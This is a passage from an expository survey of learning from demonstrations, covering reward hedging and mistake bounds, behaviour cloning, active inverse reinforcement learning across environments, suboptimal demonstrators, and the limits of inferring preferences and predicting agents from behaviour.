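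| Does the reward accept the demonstration? | Does it accept the learner's answer? | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes or no | 0 |
| yes | yes | unchanged |
| yes | no | doubled |

The learner discards any candidate reward that marks a correct demonstration as wrong, because that reward can't be the true one. If a reward marks the demonstration as correct but the learner's own answer as wrong, the learner may have made a mistake, so it doubles that reward's influence on later answers.

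This learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, however many questions it faces. To prove this, divide the total weight before an update into four parts:

- A belongs to rewards that accept only the demonstration.
- B belongs to rewards that accept only the learner's answer.
- C belongs to rewards that accept both.
- D belongs to rewards that accept neither.

The learner chose the answer with the largest total, so B + C is at least A + C, which means B is at least A. The update doubles A, keeps C and removes B and D, so the total goes from A + B + C + D to 2A + C. The difference, A − B − D, is never positive, so the total weight never exceeds its starting value, |R|.

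The true reward accepts every demonstration, so the learner never discards it. Its weight doubles at each mistake and reaches 2ᴹ after M mistakes. One weight can't exceed the total, so

2ᴹ ≤ |R|, and therefore M ≤ log₂|R|.

With a million candidate rewards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) applies this result to text generation. It describes the result as surprising because the learner gets no feedback on its own answers.

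Without the doubling, the learner would take a majority vote among the rewards that still fit the data. Joshi and colleagues show that this simpler rule can make nearly half as many mistakes as there are rewards. Suppose eight rewards remain. Only the true reward rejects the first of two answers, and only one false reward rejects the second. Each answer gets seven votes, so the learner may pick the wrong one. The demonstration then eliminates only that one false reward, so the next question can produce the same tie, with six votes each. With doubling, the true reward has a weight of 2 by the next question. If that question has the same pattern, the answer the true reward rejects gets a total of 6 and the other gets 7, so the learner picks the correct one.

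The learner also avoids both failures of maximum likelihood. In the example with r₀ and r₀₁, answer 0 has weight 2 and answer 1 has weight 1, so the learner answers 0 to every question even before it sees a demonstration. On the grid, the learner takes the demonstrated route because it is the only sequence that both rewards accept.

For fixed data, the learner runs through the m demonstrations once and stores the policy it used at each step. To answer a new question, it picks one of these m policies at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, its success rate falls short of a perfect demonstrator's by at most

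(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m.

With a million rewards, a shortfall of 5% and a 5% chance of failure, the bound comes to about 7,700 demonstrations. It doesn't depend on how many answers are possible or how many are correct.

### Imperfect demonstrators

If the demonstrator sometimes gives wrong answers, the learner can't discard a reward after one disagreement, so a softer version of the update reduces that reward's weight instead. The learner then aims to do as well as the demonstrator. The number of demonstrations needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that no learner restricted to one answer can avoid the 1/ε² growth in the worst case.

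Their example is a question with two possible answers, where the demonstrator gives the correct one slightly more than half the time, say 52%. To come within one percentage point of that accuracy, the learner must find out which answer is more common, which takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. A learner that may submit two answers can submit both and needs no demonstrations. Chakraborty and Ma show that allowing two or more answers restores the 1/ε rate in general. This is useful only if someone can pick out the correct answer afterwards, for instance by running tests on a program.

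### When copying is impossible but success is easy

Suppose every answer to every question is correct. The learner earns the full reward without any training. Copying the demonstrator, however, can be impossible.

Joshi and colleagues prove this with 2m equally likely questions and two possible answers. For each question, a separate coin toss determines the answer that the demonstrator always gives. After m demonstrations, the learner has seen at most half of the questions. On each unseen question, the total variation distance between its guess and the demonstrator's answer is at least 1/2 on average. Averaged over all questions, the distance is therefore at least 1/4 for any learner and any m. A small total variation distance guarantees a small gap in return, but here the gap is zero even though the distance is large.

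It is also impossible to tell from the demonstrations whether r₀ or r₀₁ is the true reward, but the weight-update learner doesn't have to identify it, because it uses its weights only to choose an answer. Joshi and colleagues call this approach "reward hedging" and distinguish it from inverse reinforcement learning for this reason.

The reward class R still has to exclude most conceivable rewards. If R allowed any non-empty set of the 81 sequences on each of n unrelated grids, log₂|R| would be almost 81n, and the bound would permit a mistake on every grid. Keeping R small therefore requires outside knowledge of what can count as success.

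### The case for cloning

Cloning works well if the demonstrator really does belong to a small class. Building on the work of Foster and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood then falls short of an optimal demonstrator by at most

6 log(2|Π|/δ) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses the squared Hellinger distance,

Σ (√p − √e)²,

where p and e are the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator give a particular answer. Standard results on maximum likelihood show that this distance, averaged over questions, is no larger than the bound. An optimal demonstrator never gives a wrong answer, so e = 0 for every wrong answer and its term in the sum is just p. These terms add up to the learner's error rate, which therefore can't exceed the distance.

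This rate holds even if the expert chooses among correct answers at random, provided that Π contains that expert. Foster and colleagues had found that cloning a random expert is generally slower, because the error includes a term of the form √(σ² log|Π| / m), where σ² measures how much the value of the expert's choices varies around its average. If all the choices are equally good, as with the six routes, σ² is zero and this term disappears.

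The table summarises the error rates with an optimal demonstrator, leaving out constants and the dependence on δ.

| Learner | Small demonstrator class | Small reward class |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | log\|Π\| / m | may never learn |
| Weight-update learner | log\|Π\| / m | log\|R\| / m |

In the left-hand column, the weight-update learner uses the rewards constructed earlier from Π and matches cloning's rate. It also works in the right-hand column, but only the left-hand column applies if the designer knows more about the demonstrator than about what makes an answer correct.

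### Which assumption suits real fine-tuning

Joshi and colleagues think the reward-class assumption is closer to how people use language models, since users want a good answer and rarely care whose writing style it follows. This is convincing for mathematics and programming, where a short program can check whether a proof or a piece of code is correct, while the people who write such answers differ in many ways. For essays and advice, it is less clear that quality is easier to model than writing style.

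The demonstrator-class assumption looks more plausible when another language model writes the training answers, because a similar network could in principle reproduce that model's probabilities. Nobody knows how closely either assumption holds for a typical fine-tuning set, which may mix answers from many people and models.

Both guarantees also require the class to contain a correct candidate. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, extend the mistake bound to infinite classes. They also show that when no candidate is correct, the learner's excess mistakes over the best candidate can grow in proportion to the number of questions, even with only three candidates. If the learner is also told whether each of its answers was correct, the excess grows more slowly than the number of questions, for any class on which a learner with this feedback can make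 only finitely many mistakes when the class contains a correct candidate.

They also criticise how Joshi and colleagues measure success with imperfect demonstrations. That measure judges the learner by the reward that accepts the demonstrations most often. A reward that accepts every answer always fits best, and it counts no answer as a mistake.

Seeing only one demonstrated answer per question can put a learner at a disadvantage in infinite classes. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three answers and two kinds of task. In the first kind, answer 1 is always correct, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. In the second kind, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 is always wrong. A learner that asks once whether 1 is correct can answer every later question correctly, with 1 in the first kind of task and 2 in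 the second.

But if the demonstrator never shows answer 1, the two kinds of task look the same, so no number of demonstrations is enough to learn this class. This result doesn't contradict the log₂|R| bound, because the choice between answers 2 and 3 can differ on each of infinitely many questions, which makes R infinite.

Even when a class can be learned from demonstrations, the number needed can grow roughly as (1/ε)^ℓ, where ℓ is the largest number of correct answers to a question. Hanneke and colleagues prove that some of these classes need only about 1/ε examples if each example lists every correct answer, or if the learner can check whether its own answer is correct. A developer with a reliable checker may therefore gain more from using it than from collecting more demonstrations.

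### The cost of computing the new learner

The weight-update learner keeps a separate weight for every candidate reward. A reward network with N parameters of 32 bits each can represent up to 2³²ᴺ rewards. With ten parameters, that is about 10⁹⁶ rewards, far more than any computer could store. The learner must also find the best answer among all possible texts, which is itself hard.

The guarantee is weak at this scale too. For a network with a billion parameters, log₂|R| can be as high as 32 billion, so the bound permits more mistakes than a fine-tuning set has examples. The guarantee for cloning is just as loose when it is based on the number of parameters. Neither bound explains why a large model can be fine-tuned successfully on a modest number of examples. That success probably depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

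Joshi and colleagues expect that simplified versions of their learner could be practical, but their paper is purely theoretical. They leave open which reward class to use, since a developer usually starts fine-tuning with a pretrained policy and no reward model. Chakraborty and Ma face the same computational problem with several answers per question. It is not yet known whether approximate searches and weight updates would preserve their guarantees.

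## Evidence from several environments or several demonstrators

A learner with the wrong reward can still do well in the environment where the expert demonstrated the task, but it is more likely to fail when the environment changes. Suppose someone blocks cell (3,1) on the grid, so that trying to enter it has the same effect as waiting. The table compares four rewards from earlier sections.

| Reward | Best successful route | Best failed episode | What the learner does |
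|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 0 | takes one of five routes to (3,3) |
| Copying | −2 | 0 | pushes against the block |
| Nearest-neighbour | −1 | 0 | stays at (1,1) or (2,1) |
| Transport | −2 | −3 | goes right, up, right, up |

Under the nearest-neighbour reward, the learner can score 0 by standing at (2,1), while every route to the goal leaves the demonstrated cells and loses at least 1. Of the 81 move sequences, 16 stay within (1,1) and (2,1), and all 16 score 0.

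The transport reward does better. Standing at (2,1) scores −6, because three of the visits pair with (3,1), (3,2) and (3,3), at distances of 1, 2 and 3. The route right, up, right, up scores −2 and reaches the goal. This is partly luck, because a good route happens to run close to the demonstrated one. If someone also blocks (2,2), the only remaining route to the goal is up, up, right, right, which scores −8. The transport reward then favors standing at (2,1), while the goal reward still leads the learner to (3,3).

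### What a changed environment can rule out

Watching the expert in a changed environment helps for the same reason. More recordings from the original grid could not separate the copying reward from the goal reward, but one recording from the blocked grid can. If the expert now goes right, up, right, up, it gets −2 under the copying reward when it could have got 0, so the copying reward can't explain what the expert did. The nearest-neighbour reward can't explain it either.

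The corner reward, which gives 10 for reaching (3,3) and 1 for each step that ends at (3,1), is still consistent with this test because nobody can enter the corner. Blocking (3,3) instead would be a better test. An expert who likes the corner would go to (3,1) and stay there for a total reward of 3, while an expert who cares only about the goal would have no reason to go anywhere in particular.

A zero reward is consistent with demonstrations from any number of environments or experts, unless the learner assumes, as in the entropy-regularised model, that experts choose at random among equally good actions.

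### What one environment reveals

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) uses this model to decide where the expert should demonstrate next. A robotics lab can easily change the weight or friction of an object, but every demonstration needs a skilled operator. The learner has a fixed list of environments that share one reward but differ in their transition rules or starting states. It picks one, receives a demonstration from the expert there, and then picks again, so the method is not strictly offline.

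The reward is a weighted sum of known features, θ · φ. Let v be some change to the weights. An environment reveals v only if adding it to the reward would change how the expert behaves there. Villin and colleagues measure this sensitivity by the curvature of the expert's best achievable value. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, the curvature in direction v is

η · Var(v · φ(τ)),

where φ(τ) holds the feature totals along one of the expert's trajectories and η is the inverse of the temperature λ. If trajectories differ a lot in how much of v they collect, the expert's choices among them show whether v is part of the reward. If they all collect the same amount, the variance is 0 and no number of demonstrations in that environment will help. Potential shaping and rewards in unreachable cells both have zero curvature.

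For example, demonstrations on the grid cannot reveal an equal bonus on (2,1) and (1,2) when the learner cannot wait. In a second environment where going up from (1,1) leads straight to (2,2), the expert collects the bonus only by going right. If the expert goes each way half the time, the variance in whether it collects the bonus is 1/4. A bonus of b would multiply the odds of going right by e^(ηb), so enough demonstrations there would reveal it.

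A change to the reward is undetectable from demonstrations in two environments only if it is undetectable in each one. Suppose the reward has three weights and the undetectable changes in each environment form a plane. Both planes contain the line of constant changes, which are undetectable in any task of fixed length. Unless the planes coincide, they meet only in that line, so demonstrations from the two environments together determine the reward up to a constant.

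With more weights the geometry is more complicated, but two sufficiently different environments can still be enough. Villin and colleagues take this result from earlier work, including a 2024 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour that states the condition in terms of the angles between the two sets of invisible changes. When the sets nearly coincide, a reward learned in one environment works well in the other, but adding demonstrations from the second provides little new information.

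### Choosing the next environment

The method warms up by going through the available environments in turn, because identifying an informative environment requires a rough estimate of the reward. It then sums the curvature collected so far in each direction and searches for the environment that would add the most relative to that total.

Suppose environment A reveals only one reward weight and environment B reveals only another, and each demonstration adds 1 to the curvature for the weight it reveals. After nine demonstrations in A and one in B, another in A would increase the curvature for A's weight by a ninth, while another in B would double the curvature for B's, so the learner chooses B.

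Villin and colleagues prove that the learner's loss in the worst of the available environments then falls at a rate of about 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of demonstrations. This is because the error in the weights shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and near the true weights the loss grows with the square of that error. After the warm-up, the rate does not depend on how many environments are on the list. If the learner instead kept cycling through 100 environments of which only one was informative, it would waste 99 demonstrations in every round.

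The bound has a second term for any environment that isn't on the list. This term covers the parts of the reward that matter in that environment but that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

In one set of experiments, each learner saw 100 demonstrations from ten random environments with 20 states and five actions, then was tested on 1,000 unseen environments. In some training sets, the environments all differed from one another by similar amounts, and in others a few were much more isolated than the rest. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

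| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| All environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Cloning beat IRL when each learned from only one environment. In this test, rewards transferred better than policies only when the demonstrations came from several environments, though researchers often cite better transfer as a reason to use IRL. Having several environments mattered much more than choosing them cleverly, except in the uneven sets.

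The largest reduction in demonstrations came in mazes of 49 cells with three goals of different value. With 100 layouts to choose from, active choice achieved the same loss with 20 demonstrations as going through the layouts in turn did with 100. Villin and colleagues report this fivefold reduction for the version without a warm-up, which their theorem doesn't cover. The version with a warm-up caught up only after about 60 demonstrations.

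The learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. If the expert wanders at random in such a maze, the learner can infer that no reachable cell is worth more than the others. Similarly, blocking (3,3) would reveal a preference for the corner.

A variant that picks all the environments in advance would suit a lab that can book the expert only once. It did well on the random environments, but on the mazes it did worse than going through the layouts in turn, so feedback between demonstrations seems to matter.

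All this relies on strong assumptions. The learner must be given the features and transition rule of every environment, as well as η, which sets how random the expert is. If the expert's true value is η′, the loss grows with (η′/η − 1)², and more demonstrations don't remove it. An error of 10% gives a factor of 0.01, and 50% gives 0.25. The experiments also covered only small problems with finitely many states.

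The theory still doesn't cover an expert who never varies, although Villin and colleagues suggest approximating one with a large η. The model also still wrongly infers a preference from a habit if the habit persists across environments.

### Demonstrators who are not optimal

Evidence can also come from several people in the same environment. In their 2026 paper on learning without an optimal demonstrator, Kim and colleagues assume that nobody in the data performs the task optimally, but that someone can state how far from optimal each demonstrator is at most. A reward stays in the feasible set if, for every demonstrator k,

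best possible return − return of demonstrator k ≤ εₖ,

where εₖ is the stated limit. Each demonstrator adds one such condition, so the set can shrink or stay the same but never grow.

On the grid, suppose one demonstrator takes the right, right, up, up route in 90% of episodes and waits at the start in the rest, and that the stated limit on the shortfall from the best possible return is 0.15. Suppose also that the demonstrator's reward is 1 for reaching the goal plus a bonus c for each step that ends in the corner (3,1). The best possible return is 1 + c as long as c is at most 0.5, and the demonstrator averages 0.9(1 + c). The shortfall is therefore 0.1(1 + c), which stays within the limit for any c up to 0.5, so the demonstrator could have any bonus in that range.

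Suppose a second demonstrator takes the mirror-image route in 90% of episodes and, like the first, waits in the rest. The second demonstrator never visits the corner and averages 0.9, so the shortfall is 0.1 + c. This lowers the largest possible bonus from 0.5 to 0.05. Together the two demonstrators nearly rule out a preference for the corner, although neither is optimal. They can't rule it out completely because the slack in the limits still allows a small bonus.

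Limits like these only make sense if the scale of the reward is fixed, since dividing every reward by ten would also divide every shortfall by ten. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be nonnegative and to add up to 1 over all pairs of states and actions. They then prove that a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if

ε < α / N,

where N is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time that the new one spends on other pairs. If the earlier data contain only the four moves of the demonstrated route, someone who always takes the mirror-image route has α = 1, so any limit below 1/4 is enough.

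The proof uses a reward that assigns the same positive value to every action already demonstrated and zero to any other, which is the copying reward rescaled. This reward explains all the earlier demonstrators perfectly, but the new demonstrator falls short by α/N under it. Adding a demonstrator who solves the task differently, with a tight enough limit, therefore rules out the copying reward built from the earlier ones.

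Shrinking the set of rewards is useful only if the remaining rewards are right. Kim and colleagues measure this by how badly the optimal policy could do under any reward still in the set. One of their bounds is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the optimal policy and the demonstrators' limits are low. Their other result requires, for every wrong reward, a demonstrator whose stated limit is nearly exact and whose condition that reward would violate, but no demonstrator has to be close to optimal. Finitely many demonstrators can be enough, but someone has to know quite precisely how suboptimal they are. A limit that is too loose excludes few rewards, and one that is too strict can exclude the true reward. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues propose tuning them, which again raises the question of what to tune them against.

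A constant reward also satisfies every condition for any number of demonstrators, so Kim and colleagues again select the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators and a worse policy.

They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. A score of 0 means that the truly optimal behaviour is also optimal under the learned reward. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the feasible-set method's average score fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with 20, the last of whom was optimal. Maximum-entropy IRL on the pooled data fell from 0.594 to 0.330. When each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from the others', the feasible-set method still improved from 0.389 to 0.043, while maximum entropy barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. Pooling can make frequent mistakes look like preferences, whereas the feasible-set method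 applies a separate condition to each demonstrator, which allows them to be wrong in different places. A constant reward would also score 0, so the result depends on how a reward is selected from the feasible set as well as on the set itself.

The language-model test used arithmetic problems that require a chain of one to five tool calls. Five demonstrators each used one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the other four. A scoring model built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, had to rank the correct answer above one with at most one mistake. It did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, below the 50% a constant reward would get.

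The model improved, but it still got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong when the demonstrators together covered every tool. Kim and colleagues tested the ranking directly and did not train a new policy on it, so it is unclear how well a model trained on these scores would answer.

### When nobody knows how the expert chooses

Both proposals make an assumption about how behaviour follows from the reward. Villin and colleagues fix how random the expert's behaviour is, and Kim and colleagues limit how far each demonstrator can fall short of optimal behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) examines what can be inferred about the reward without such an assumption.

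They describe a person by two parts, a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. At least four produce the demonstrated route on the grid:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises the return, going right first in a tie | Goal reward |
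| Minimises the return, going right first in a tie | Goal reward times −1 |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | Copying reward |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever the reward | Zero |

Observing the person in more environments doesn't help distinguish a maximiser of the goal reward from a minimiser of its negative. If someone blocks (3,1), both take the same detour. The entropy-regularised model has the same problem. Its probabilities depend only on the product of η and the reward, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer the person's complete policy, so the observer can learn nothing more by watching.

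This is a serious problem for a learner meant to help the person. Suppose it reaches (3,3) with probability x. Its loss is 1 − x if the person wants to be there and x if the person wants to stay away, so one of these losses is at least a half. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general theorem that, whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward is at least half of the worst possible loss.

Choosing the simplest explanation does little to distinguish a person who maximises a goal from one who minimises its negative, even though the second seems odd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a goal and a way of pursuing it, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program only has to flip two signs to turn the true pair into its negative, so the two pairs are about equally simple.

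The habit can be stored as the rule "do what a maximiser of the goal reward would do", combined with a reward of zero, so it doesn't require a very long list of what to do in every possible grid. Any program for the true pair can also compute the behaviour, and a few more lines turn that behaviour into a habit or a copying reward, so these explanations are never much longer than the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the true pair probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large they are, and the behaviour alone doesn't contain this information. They cite evidence that people's judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions. They present this claim as a conjecture, and it is less secure than the result about signs. Both claims depend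 on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest program.

Such a tie would hardly matter in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. No data will ever change their relative probability, but anyone who only wants predictions can use either. For a robot that acts on someone's preferences, the choice matters because the goal reward and its negative lead to opposite actions.

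### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People infer preferences all the time and often agree on them, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. A designer has to work out how few assumptions are enough.

Assuming that the demonstrator is roughly rational is enough to rule out the negative of the goal reward. In Kim and colleagues' terms, a demonstrator who always reaches (3,3) falls short of the optimum by 1 under that reward, so any limit below 1 on the shortfall excludes it. A stronger assumption is that the demonstrator is rational apart from random errors. This fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly, because the model infers a preference from the repetition. Other researchers model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer the bias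 and the preferences together. This works to the extent that the list of biases is correct.

Preferring simple explanations becomes useful again once the planner is fixed. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* assumes an entropy-regularised expert whose reward may change over time, and gives an exact, efficient method for finding the explanation with the fewest changes. Some ambiguity remains, as in the paper's example of someone who walks from A to B and may either like B or dislike A.

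Other kinds of feedback can also help. A person could tell the learner that up, up, right, right is as good as the demonstrated route, which would exclude the copying reward, the corner reward and both closeness rewards. Kim and colleagues' method can also use comparisons between demonstrators as further conditions on the reward. However, such feedback is still behaviour, and it counts as evidence only if the learner assumes that the person means what they say.

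Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the decision process. In their example, a poker player, Alice, calls a bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, Bob, and want him to win, having concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. An observer could learn which calculation she made from her program, but not from her action alone. To do so, the observer must know what the parts of the program stand for, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for code with labelled variables.

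### Predicting behaviour when the reward is known

Even knowing the reward and the planner isn't always enough to predict what an agent will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the observer can see the reward the agent maximises, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it is observed. The observer doesn't know the agent's model of the world, which determines what the agent expects after a change. On the grid, an agent might believe that blocking (3,1) also locks (3,2). Once (3,1) is blocked, it would take a route along the top, and nothing it did before the change would have revealed this belief.

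The main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In the data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. All of these patients have a good outcome under treatment 1, and half of them do under treatment 0. The system will now treat patients who also take a drug that forces everyone's blood pressure to that value, and the question is which treatment it will choose.

Among the 40%, treatment 1 helps more patients than treatment 0, and the difference is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 of all patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at the new blood pressure, so the system might predict that treatment 1 helps all of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse. The overall difference it predicts can therefore be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The data have narrowed this range, which was originally −1 to 1, but the system could still choose either treatment.

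If more than two-thirds of patients had this blood pressure naturally, with the same outcomes, the lower end would be above 0 and the observer could rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that their condition for ruling out a decision is exact for changes of this kind. Whenever the condition fails, two world models fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different choices. If the observer knows that something will change but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

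Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the system's own predictions may be off by a total variation distance of 0.1, the lower end moves from −0.4 to −0.55. If the system pursues a proxy that indicates a good outcome in at least 90% of truly good cases, the bound on the lower end is −0.64. With no known link between the proxy and the observed reward, the lower end is −1 and the behaviour is uninformative. Watching the system in several environments can narrow the range again, because a world model then has to fit the system's behaviour in all of them.
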